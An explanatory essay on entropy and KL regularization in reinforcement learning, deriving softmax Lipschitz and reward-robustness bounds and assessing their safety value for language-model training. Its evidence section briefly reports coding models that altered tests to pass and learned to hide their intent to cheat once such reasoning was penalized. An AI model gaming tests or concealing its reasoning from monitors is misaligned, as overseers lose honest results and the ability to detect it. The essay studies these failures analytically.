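# Entropy and KL regularization as a way to make policies vary continuously with value errors

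## How an agent turns value estimates into actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. Many such agents estimate how much reward each available action will bring. The simplest way to use these estimates is to take the action with the highest estimate. Entropy regularization adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, and KL regularization subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed reference behaviour. Under either objective, the best behaviour is to choose actions randomly, with a higher estimate making an action more likely but not certain. Small changes in the estimates then cause only small changes in the probabilities.

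Engineers mostly adopted entropy and KL regularization for practical reasons, such as better exploration and steadier training. The safety question is whether making the policy vary smoothly with value estimates also limits harm when those estimates, or the rewards behind them, are wrong.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies this setting to language models, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself.

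Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, justify this by imagining that the process stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step, and that the agent adds up its rewards until then. The expected number of steps, called the effective horizon, is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so an agent that can earn at most 1 per step can expect at most 100 in total.

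The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward of taking a in s and acting by a given rule afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( max Q(s′, a′) )

Here the maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over the next state. An agent seldom has the exact Q-values and must estimate them from experience. The value error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the estimated and correct Q-values.

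Comparing policies takes a few more quantities. The entropy of a policy in a given state, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures its randomness: it is 0 when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of π from a second policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

KL(π‖π₀) is the expected log-ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, under π. It is zero only when the policies agree, and infinite if π gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under π₀. Swapping the two policies generally changes its value. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Total variation distance, which is easier to picture, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

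### Two actions of almost equal value

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, worth 1.00 and 0.99. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so with accurate estimates it takes the first. If the estimate for the second action is too high by 0.02, at 1.01, the greedy policy's probability of taking that action goes from 0 to 1, which is a total variation distance of 1, the maximum possible.

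A softmax policy, also known as a Boltzmann policy, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β). The number β is the temperature. With two actions only the difference in value matters:

probability of the second action = 1 / (1 + exp((Q₁ − Q₂)/β))

At β = 0.1 the correct values give a probability of about 0.475. The error changes the difference from 0.01 to −0.01, which raises the probability to about 0.525, a total variation distance of 0.05. The same error would move the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 at β = 0.01, but only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 at β = 1. The temperature sets how large a difference in value must be to affect the policy strongly.

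The greedy policy's jump does not depend on these numbers. Xu proves that when finitely many actions tie for best, any rule that settles on one of them is discontinuous at that point, because an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can switch the choice. Choosing uniformly at random among the tied actions does not remove the jump. If m actions tie, a tiny change in favour of one of them moves the uniform policy by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half. A small change in the rewards changes the Q-values only slightly, so the discontinuity comes from the step where the agent picks the maximum.

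The jump loses little value here. The misled greedy agent loses 0.01, while the softmax agent loses about 0.005 on average. The softmax agent loses nearly as much even when its estimates are perfect, in which case the greedy agent loses nothing. Fox and colleagues note that, in general, confusing two actions of nearly equal value hardly matters and noise rarely hides a large gap, so a greedy policy loses value mainly when the gap and the noise are of similar size. But they add that errors spread from state to state as the agent learns, so a plainly bad action can look best because it leads to a region whose value the agent has badly overestimated.

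Picking the maximum of several noisy estimates also favours overestimated ones. In the example, the misled agent expects 1.01 and gets 0.99. Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Fox and colleagues gave it as their reason for penalizing deterministic policies early in learning, when the estimates are noisiest.

### The regularized objective and its solution

The softmax formula may look like an arbitrary way to blur a maximum, but it is the exact solution of an optimization problem. Take a single state, fix a reference policy π₀, and let the agent maximize expected value minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

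J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve this in a few lines. Start from a candidate policy:

πᵦ(a) = π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

The normalizer Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log πᵦ(a) = log π₀(a) + Q(a)/β − log Z. Insert this into the definition of the KL divergence of any policy π from πᵦ:

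KL(π‖πᵦ) = KL(π‖π₀) − (1/β) Σ π(a) Q(a) + log Z

Multiply by β and rearrange:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖πᵦ)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. So πᵦ is the unique regularized optimum, and it attains the value β log Z. The identity predates its use here; *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) calls it the Gibbs or Donsker–Varadhan variational formula.

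The solution is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two actions a and b that the reference allows,

πᵦ(a)/πᵦ(b) = ( π₀(a)/π₀(b) ) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b))/β )

The agent starts from the reference policy's odds and multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in value. If the reference takes the first action 90% of the time in the two-action example, then at β = 0.1 the agent takes the second action with probability of about 0.091 with correct values and 0.109 with the error. An action that the reference never takes stays at probability zero however high its Q-value, but one that it takes once in a million cases can become the agent's usual choice if its Q-value exceeds the others by enough multiples of β.

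As β grows, the regularized optimum approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the greedy choice among the actions that the reference allows. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a temperature means nothing until one knows the scale of the rewards. (Notation varies: some papers write the temperature as α or τ, and others use β or η for its inverse.)

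An entropy bonus is the special case of a uniform reference. If π₀ gives each of n actions probability 1/n, then KL(π‖π₀) = log n − H(π), and the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + β · H(π) − β log n

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Rewarding randomness and penalizing departure from uniform choice therefore give the same policy, the plain softmax.

### From one choice to a sequence

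When choices follow one another, the penalty applies at every step, and the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of r − β · KL. The single-state solution then holds in each state, provided that the Q-values also count the penalties still to come. They satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Qᵦ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( Vᵦ(s′) )

Vᵦ(s) = β log Σ π₀(a|s) exp( Qᵦ(s, a)/β )

The second line, a log-sum-exp, replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation. Its value lies between the average Q-value under the reference and the highest Q-value. In the two-action example with a uniform reference, it is 0.9951 at β = 0.1, just above the average of 0.995, and 0.9993 at β = 0.001. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the soft equation becomes the ordinary one as the temperature goes to zero. An agent can solve both equations the same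 way, by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This works for the soft equation because, as Fox and colleagues prove, each application shrinks the largest gap between two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes two common shortcuts that resemble this objective but are not equivalent to it. In Boltzmann exploration, the agent learns ordinary Q-values, using the hard maximum, and applies a softmax only when it acts. In the usual "entropy regularization" of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, training raises the policy's entropy at the states the agent visits. Unlike the full objective, neither shortcut gives the agent a reason to steer towards states where it will have many good options later.

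Haarnoja and colleagues illustrate the full objective with a simulated four-legged robot whose reward depends only on speed. The best policy under this objective runs in all directions equally often, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer would settle on an arbitrary one. A guarantee proved for the regularized optimum does not automatically cover an agent trained by a shortcut rather than on the full objective.

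### Where the objective came from

Researchers in several fields reached this objective separately. According to Levine, Williams and Peng added an entropy term to a policy-gradient method in 1991 to keep policies from becoming deterministic too soon. Control theorists reached it through KL control, which Todorov and Kappen developed in the 2000s. KL control penalizes the controller by the KL divergence between the state transitions under the controller and those that would occur without it. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* sets out this formulation in detail. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy principle for the reverse problem, inferring a person's rewards from observed behaviour, and the name "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" goes back to their work.

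Levine unifies these ideas by treating control as probabilistic inference. The reference policy serves as the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the agent acts according to the posterior. The method is exact when the environment is deterministic. In a stochastic environment, naive inference makes the agent act as if it could choose which outcomes occur, so one very good outcome dominates the calculation even if disaster is more likely. Holding the environment's true transition probabilities fixed corrects this, which is why the soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over next states and a log-sum-exp only over actions.

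Between 2015 and 2017, several papers, including those by Fox and Haarnoja, incorporated the penalty into the Bellman equation and developed practical learning algorithms from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on rewards derived from human judgments, later used the same objective. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), the reference policy is uniform in maximum-entropy methods and is the pretrained model when developers fine-tune a language model.

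### Four views of the smoothing

Some researchers regard smooth behaviour as a safety property in itself. Xu proves that entropy regularization limits the change in a policy to a fixed multiple of the change in reward (a Lipschitz bound), though it also makes the policy more random. Others value regularization as protection against wrong rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximizing the penalized objective amounts to maximizing reward against an imagined opponent who may alter the rewards within limits. Still others think the real safeguard is closeness to a reference policy that people already have reason to trust, and that smoothness is a by-product. Some object that regularization gives up too much reward. Liu bounds this loss by β log n/(1 − γ) for a uniform reference over n actions, and *Optimal Rates of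 Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies the exact rate at which it declines. Critics of the guarantees dispute whether a small change in probabilities means a small change in harm, whether rewards are still roughly right in the situations that optimization leads to, and how much the penalty helps when the reference policy is itself flawed.

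## The case for smooth policies: small errors, small changes in behaviour

In a game such as Go, only the result counts, so it hardly matters which of two equally good moves a program plays. Xu argues that language models are different, because people use the output itself and the reward only roughly measures what they want. Two answers that earn the same reward can differ in honesty, tone or soundness of reasoning. A developer who tests a model, adjusts its reward slightly and trains it again wants the old test results to stay roughly valid. The case for smooth policies is that regularization can guarantee this in advance, with a bound that anyone can compute, while a greedy policy offers no such guarantee.

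### Where a greedy policy jumps

The Q-values themselves respond smoothly to the reward. Suppose that two reward functions differ by at most ε in any state and action, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal Q-values. By the Bellman equation, two Q-values can differ because the immediate rewards differ, by at most ε, and because the values of the next state differ, by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore

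D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can multiply a change in its input. The map from rewards to optimal Q-values has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

Xu's proof of the greedy policy's jump starts from Q-values with a tie in some state and raises one of the tied actions by a small amount κ. Any set of Q-values is optimal for some reward function, which one finds by solving the Bellman equation for the reward:

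r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E( max Q(s′, a′) )

The reward recovered this way differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)κ, which is less than 2κ. However small κ is, this change makes the raised action the only best one, so a greedy policy that had chosen another action switches to it completely.

A better tie-breaking rule doesn't prevent jumps. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) shows that if actions are discrete and a deterministic policy varies continuously over a connected set of states (one that does not fall into separate pieces), the policy takes the same action in all of them. The lemma is about changes of state, but the same argument applies to changes in the value estimates, because the set of all possible estimates is also connected. A rule that picks a single action from the current estimates therefore either ignores them or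 jumps somewhere, so only a randomized policy can respond to them without jumping.

Suppose no value estimate is wrong by more than δ. Errors can then lower the best action's estimate by at most δ and raise another action's by at most δ, so a greedy policy still chooses the best action if its true value exceeds the next best by more than 2δ. In such a state, the greedy policy is more stable than a softmax policy, whose probabilities generally shift slightly with the errors. But when the gap is smaller than 2δ, the errors can make the greedy policy switch entirely to another action.

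Near-ties are in practice as bad as exact ties, which are rare because two real-valued estimates almost never coincide. If the gap between two action values is g, errors of slightly more than g/2 in opposite directions are enough to switch the choice. In the two-action example, where the actions are worth 1.00 and 0.99, errors just above 0.005 are enough. The policy then changes by about 2/g times the error, and this ratio grows without limit as g shrinks.

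Exact ties may not be so rare either. Xu points out that many rewards for language models are binary, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every line of reasoning that ends in the right answer then earns the same reward, so several next tokens are often equally good. Xu bases this argument on how the rewards are built and does not measure how large the gaps are in trained models.

A developer who watches only the reward may also miss a switch between actions of nearly equal value, because the reward barely changes. This matters if the actions differ in something the reward doesn't measure, such as whether the reasoning a model shows produced its answer.

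### How far a softmax policy can move

For a softmax policy, one can calculate the response to an error directly. The derivative of one action's probability with respect to each estimate is

∂π(a)/∂Q(a) = π(a) · (1 − π(a))/β

∂π(a)/∂Q(b) = −π(a) · π(b)/β, for b ≠ a

An action's probability is most sensitive to the action's own value estimate when that probability is one half, where it changes at a rate of 1/(4β). Errors of the opposite sign in the other actions' estimates can double this effect. So if no estimate changes by more than δ, no action's probability changes by more than δ/(2β).

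Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a general version of this. At temperature β the softmax function has Lipschitz constant 1/(2β), whichever p-norm one uses to measure the changes. (A p-norm measures the size of a list of numbers. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values, for p = 2 the ordinary length, and for p = ∞ the largest absolute value.) At β = 1 the constant is 1/2, and Nair shows that no smaller constant is correct. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had claimed 1/4.

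Nair also perturbed the action scores of a randomly initialized agent in CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task with two actions. At β = 0.25, where the theoretical limit is 2, the measured constant was 1.9996. This confirms that the worst case can nearly occur, but it doesn't show how a trained agent behaves.

Total variation distance counts the changes in all the actions together, so it needs a slightly different calculation, which Xu supplies. In the worst case, the estimates of some actions rise by δ and all the others fall by δ. If the first group has total probability p, probability flows into it at a rate of 2p(1 − p)δ/β, which is largest when p is one half. This gives

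TV(π, π′) ≤ δ/(2β)

where π and π′ are the policies before and after the error. The number of actions does not appear in the bound, which matters for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

A limit on total variation is weak protection against rare actions. A distance of 0.05 would, by itself, be compatible with an action going from one case in a million to one in twenty. The form of the softmax policy rules this out. An error of at most δ multiplies each term exp(Q/β) by a factor between exp(−δ/β) and exp(δ/β), and it changes the normalizer Z by a factor in the same range. Each action's probability is the ratio of the two, so

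exp(−2δ/β) ≤ π′(a)/π(a) ≤ exp(2δ/β)

If δ is a tenth of β, this factor is at most 1.22, so an action with a probability of one in a million stays below 1.3 in a million. But the factor grows exponentially with δ/β. When δ is five times β, it can reach 22,000, which would raise the same action's probability to about 2%.

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data, relies on the same property. It requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor. In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed the exponential mechanism, which scores each possible result and draws one at random, with probability proportional to a base probability times exp(score/β). The regularized optimum has the same form, with the reference policy as the base probability. If changing one record changes any score by at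 most δ, it multiplies the probability of any result by at most exp(2δ/β).

The two-action example, with δ = 0.02, shows how tight the bounds are. In the first case, only the second estimate is wrong, by +0.02. In the second case, the first estimate is also wrong, by −0.02.

| β | Bound on total variation | Actual, one estimate wrong | Actual, both wrong | Bound on factor | Largest actual factor, both wrong |
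|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 54.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

At the two higher temperatures, the total variation bound is almost exact when both estimates are wrong. At β = 0.01 it is useless, because total variation can never exceed 1. The bound on the factor is looser here because both actions are common, and an action comes near that bound only if it starts out rare.

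With only one wrong estimate, the policy moves half as far as the bound allows, because adding the same amount to every estimate in a state leaves a softmax policy unchanged. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the bound that ignores such shared errors. In this version, the total variation distance is at most the spread of the errors (the largest minus the smallest) divided by 4β. In the first case the spread is 0.02, which gives a bound of 0.05 at β = 0.1, almost exactly the actual value.

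These bounds limit how much the action probabilities change, but stable probabilities do not make individual actions predictable. At β = 0.1, the agent in the example chooses each of its two actions with probability close to one half, with or without the error, so two runs of the same agent will disagree about half the time.

### From a change in reward to a change in policy

Developers usually change rewards rather than Q-values, so the useful bound runs from the reward to the policy. The log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation, like the maximum, never changes by more than the largest change in the values that go into it. The argument for D then works as before, and a reward change of at most ε moves the soft Q-values by at most ε/(1 − γ). Xu combines this with the total variation bound:

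TV(π, π′) ≤ ε/(2β(1 − γ)) in every state

Xu proves this continuity result for a model trained with several reward functions, one for each type of task. The proof treats the model as maximizing a weighted average of these functions, with weights that may depend on the state. Here ε is the largest change in any one reward function. The result requires the weights to stay fixed while the rewards change, and Xu acknowledges that a real model might combine its rewards differently when they change.

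The bound holds for every state and every pattern of errors, and it can be applied without knowing where the ties are. Its weakness is that the constant can be large. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the constant is 500. A reward change of 0.0001 per step then moves the policy by at most 0.05 in any state, but at 0.002 per step the bound reaches 1 and no longer excludes any change in the policy. Actual changes may be much smaller, since the worst case occurs only if the reward changes keep favouring the same initial choice at every later step. Raising β to 10 would reduce the constant to 5. A β of 10 is less extreme than it sounds, because Q-values at this discount factor can differ by up to 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step.

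Xu states the result for an entropy bonus, but it applies equally to a KL penalty with any fixed reference policy. One can see this by moving the reference inside the exponential in the formula for the regularized optimum, which Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, also use for infinitely many actions:

π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) = exp( (Q(a) + β log π₀(a))/β )

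KL regularization toward a reference policy π₀ gives a softmax policy with a fixed bonus of β log π₀(a) added to each action's Q-value. Because the bonuses are fixed, a change in the Q-values changes the softmax inputs by the same amount for every reference, so the Lipschitz constant is also the same.

The reference does affect how much the policy moves in a particular case. If the reference takes the first action 90% of the time, the error in the two-action example changes the second action's probability by 0.018 at β = 0.1, instead of 0.05 with a uniform reference. The change is largest when the policy splits probability evenly between the actions, and a reference that strongly favours one action keeps the policy away from an even split. This analysis assumes that the reference stays fixed, since changing it also changes the policy and is a separate source of error.

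### When the policy affects its own estimates

Researchers used smooth policies for stability well before anyone discussed them as a safety measure. Instability arose in reinforcement learning with function approximation, where the agent estimates values with a formula that has relatively few parameters instead of storing a separate estimate for every state and action. The formula fits best in the states that the agent visits most. A new policy leads to different states, which changes the fit and can change which action looks best. A greedy policy may then switch back and forth indefinitely. Geoffrey Gordon described this in the 1990s as "chattering" in SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the Q-values of the policy it is currently following.

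In 2000, Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed that approximate value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation and refits the formula after each round, may have no fixed point, meaning no set of estimates that the next round would leave unchanged. They proposed a variant in which the agent keeps exploring, and proved that it always has at least one. Continuity makes such a proof possible, because a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself always has a fixed point, while a map with jumps can skip over the point where one would have been.

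An algorithm may fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. In 2002 Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup proved that a method that alternates between estimating Q-values with SARSA and improving the policy converges to the same solution from any starting policy. Their proof requires the improvement step to give every action some minimum probability and to be a Lipschitz function of the estimates with a sufficiently small constant. A softmax policy has a small constant when its temperature is high. Shangtong Zhang, Remi Tachet des Combes and Romain Laroche extended the analysis to larger constants in 2023, but proved only that SARSA approaches a bounded region, where it may keep oscillating.

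The same pattern appears in mean-field games, which model large populations where each agent responds to how the others are distributed across states, and the agents' actions in turn change that distribution. Akbaş and colleagues cite a result by Cui and Koeppl that, in games of finite length, if agents always pick a single best response, the map from one population behaviour to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz.

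Akbaş and colleagues prove that, with an entropy bonus, repeated updating converges to a single population distribution if the temperature exceeds a threshold they calculate and the environment is not too sensitive to small changes. But they note, citing Yardim and colleagues, that such guarantees need heavy regularization, which shifts the solution away from the equilibrium of the original game.

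Any positive temperature makes the policy continuous in the value estimates. But if the policy also influences those estimates, a small error can grow with each round of updating unless the temperature is high enough for the strength of that feedback. A developer would therefore need to know how strong the feedback is.

### Evidence from training language models

Xu tested the theory's prediction of instability by training three models from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large model that handles text and images. The training prompts fell into three groups (safety, human values and general tasks), each with its own reward model. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same data in the same proportions and differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data lacked about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify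 as unsafe or normal.

Xu then compared the models on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution. Model-1 differed markedly from the other two, and Xu takes this as strong evidence that small changes in reward can shift the policy substantially.

The experiment supports less than that. Xu charts the benchmark differences but gives no figure for how much the safety reward changed, so readers cannot compare the change in behaviour with the change in reward. Xu also mentions no repeat runs with different random seeds. As Xu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, training noise can produce different policies from identical rewards, so without repeats readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the reward.

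The models were also trained with a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. If a whole response is treated as a single action, the total variation bound at that temperature reaches 1 once the reward changes by 0.002, so large shifts would be compatible with the theory even in a regularized model. Testing the safety argument would require repeating the same reward change at several temperatures and checking whether the shift shrinks as β rises. Xu did not run this test, and lists the lack of systematic empirical validation among the paper's limitations.

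For most of the other evidence, Xu reinterprets experiments that different teams ran for different purposes. In one, OpenAI researchers trained models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without revealing that intention. In another, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised human evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8.

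Xu reads these as jumps in policy caused by flawed rewards. The rewards were flawed, but the results do not show that a small change in reward caused a large change in behaviour, and Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in the coding experiment is unknown. If cheating earns much more reward than honest work, a model can move towards cheating without any discontinuity. A softmax policy would also move once the difference in reward was several times β.

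Another of Xu's cases points to a drawback of smoothness. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to keep its reasoning to a requested length by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracting 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker among correct answers and notes that sudden shifts in behaviour like this can be useful to developers.

The bound that limits the effect of a small error in the reward also limits the effect of a small correction to it, such as a length penalty. Suppose an answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 in reward. At β = 0.01, this penalty would multiply the odds in favour of an equally correct answer of the right length by exp(30), so the model would almost always produce that answer instead. At β = 1, it would multiply them by only 1.35, and the model would still produce many answers of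 the wrong length.

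## The case for regularization as insurance against wrong rewards

The Lipschitz bounds limit how far a policy moves when its reward changes, but not how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong reward. Some researchers value regularization because it also limits this loss. Their main argument relies on an equation that expresses the KL penalty as a worst case over possible reward errors.

### The penalty as a worst case

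Suppose an agent chooses once, using estimated rewards r(a). An imagined adversary may subtract an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action, or add to it by making Δr(a) negative. The adversary must keep to one rule:

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/β) ≤ 1

Under this rule, the most the adversary can take from a policy's expected reward is exactly the penalty, β · KL(π‖π₀). To prove this, write ν(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/β). Then ν sums to at most 1, and Δr(a) = β log(ν(a)/π₀(a)), so the expected loss is

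Σ π(a) Δr(a) = β · KL(π‖π₀) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a)/ν(a) )

The last sum cannot be negative when ν sums to at most 1, and it is zero when ν equals π. The adversary's best choice is therefore Δr(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of the others.

The rule is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty picks the policy with the best worst case over all the errors the rule allows. If the true reward is r − Δr for any allowed Δr, the agent's expected true reward is at least the penalized objective.

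Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee described this game for single decisions in 2014. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended it to sequences of decisions and to any concave objective. Brekelmans and colleagues derived the rule above for the KL penalty and similar rules for related penalties. In a sequence of decisions, the rule applies separately in each state.

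Husain and colleagues also prove that the optimal regularized policy is optimal without regularization under the worst-case reward. This result is weaker than it sounds. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case reward makes all the actions the agent might take equally good, so any other way of choosing among them would also be optimal under that reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the game with a small grid world in which an agent earns 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the worst case, when the agent is next to the goal, the reward for moving to the goal falls and the reward for moving towards the water rises. The agent withstands large changes of this kind at a high temperature, but the guaranteed minimum is low. At a low temperature it behaves almost deterministically and withstands only small changes.

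### How much error the penalty covers

Every term in the adversary's rule is positive, so no single term can exceed 1. For an action that the reference takes with probability q, this means

Δr(a) ≤ β log(1/q)

The penalty for always taking an action with reference probability q is β log(1/q). At β = 0.1, this is 1.38 for q = 10⁻⁶ and 0.07 for q = 0.5, so the penalty gives the most protection against overestimates of actions that the reference rarely takes. The same penalty applies when the estimate for such an action is correct.

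The figure of 1.38 is a ceiling, which the adversary can approach only by raising the rewards of the other actions very far. If the other estimates are exactly right, even a small overestimate of one action breaks the rule, though only slightly when the action is rare. The calculation above still gives a useful bound in such cases. For any errors at all,

expected true reward ≥ penalized objective − β log Σ π₀(a) exp(Δr(a)/β)

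The last term is the amount by which the true reward can fall below the guaranteed minimum. Suppose, for example, that every action is really worth 0, and the agent's only mistake is to overestimate one action with q = 10⁻⁶. At β = 0.1 the regularized optimum then behaves as follows:

| Overestimate | Probability of taking the action | Shortfall below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.00001 |
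| 1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 1.38 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.62 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 1.62 |

Below 1.38 the shortfall is small. Well above it, the agent takes the action almost every time, so each further unit of overestimate adds a full unit of shortfall. The protection depends on the size of the error, not on how good the action looks. If the agent estimates an action at 1 and it is really worth −10, an overestimate of 11, the agent takes it only 2.2% of the time but still loses 0.24 on average compared with its estimate. Errors this large are more common when the reward's error distribution has a heavier tail.

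Because the exponential function is convex, the errors can satisfy the rule only if their average under the reference policy is zero or negative, which means the estimated reward must not be too high on average for the reference policy's actions. A developer could check this by sampling actions from the reference policy and having people judge them carefully. As β shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes much stricter, and in the limit it allows no overestimate of any action. As β grows, the rule approaches the requirement that the average error be zero or negative.

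An entropy bonus gives the same policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, but not the same guarantee. With n actions, the entropy objective is higher by β log n. This makes it at least as high as the expected reward even when every estimate is correct, so it can't serve as a guaranteed minimum for the expected reward of a randomized policy. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine used the entropy version in their 2021 analysis, and argued in an appendix that more regularization could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this conclusion to the missing reference policy. Once the rule includes the reference, a higher temperature always allows a larger set of errors.

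### Tests with corrupted rewards

Husain and colleagues trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards and measured how much true reward they earned. They used soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method built on the maximum-entropy objective. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, they added a random amount averaging 5 wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, which made bad positions look much better. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot must run, they added an amount averaging 3 wherever the true reward was zero or negative.

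In both tasks, agents with some entropy bonus earned more true reward than agents with none. Too large a bonus hurt performance, at β = 1 in Pendulum and at β = 2.5 in HalfCheetah. This broadly fits the theory that more regularization protects against larger errors but sacrifices more reward.

However, the Pendulum test does not confirm the guarantee itself. The reward in Pendulum depends almost entirely on the pendulum's angle and speed, so the added amount was about the same for every action in a given state. An error that overstates every action by 5 breaks the adversary's rule at any temperature, so the agents did better in a case that the guarantee doesn't cover. The entropy bonus may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration. To separate that from robustness to reward errors, one would need to train agents on the correct reward at the same temperatures and see whether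 entropy helped less.

Entropy can also help for reasons unrelated to the adversarial game. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained agents to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations. They trained ten agents without noise at each of five settings of the entropy bonus, then tested them with noisy observations. Moderate bonuses reduced the damage from noise in both systems. The largest bonus helped further in the Lorenz system but was harmful in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system. The researchers reduced the bonus to zero by the end of the first quarter of training, so the agents finished on the plain objective, with no penalty left to act as insurance. The benefit must therefore have come from how the bonus steered early training.

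### Why small errors cost little

The adversarial guarantee compares what an agent earns with what it expected to earn. A different calculation compares the agent with one that has correct estimates. For a single decision, the derivation of the softmax formula showed that the objective for any policy π is β log Z − β · KL(π‖πᵦ), where πᵦ is the regularized optimum. So an agent with a learned policy π̂ falls short of the best possible objective by exactly

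loss = β · KL(π̂‖πᵦ)

Let f(a) be the error in the estimated Q-value of action a, which is at most δ in either direction. The learned policy is then proportional to πᵦ(a) exp(f(a)/β). Inserting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π̂‖πᵦ) = log E( exp( −(f − E(f))/β ) )

where both averages are over actions drawn from π̂. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds the right-hand side. If a random quantity averages zero and its values span a range of width w, the logarithm of its average exponential is at most w²/8. The errors span a range of at most 2δ, so here w is at most 2δ/β, and therefore

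loss ≤ β · (2δ/β)²/8 = δ²/(2β)

Halving the error divides this bound by four. The corresponding bound for a greedy policy is 2δ, so halving the error only halves it. The bounds differ because the regularized objective is flat at its maximum, so a small step away from the best policy reduces it very little. Expected reward without regularization is linear in the action probabilities. Its maximum is at a corner, where the agent takes one action with certainty, and the loss rises linearly as the policy moves away.

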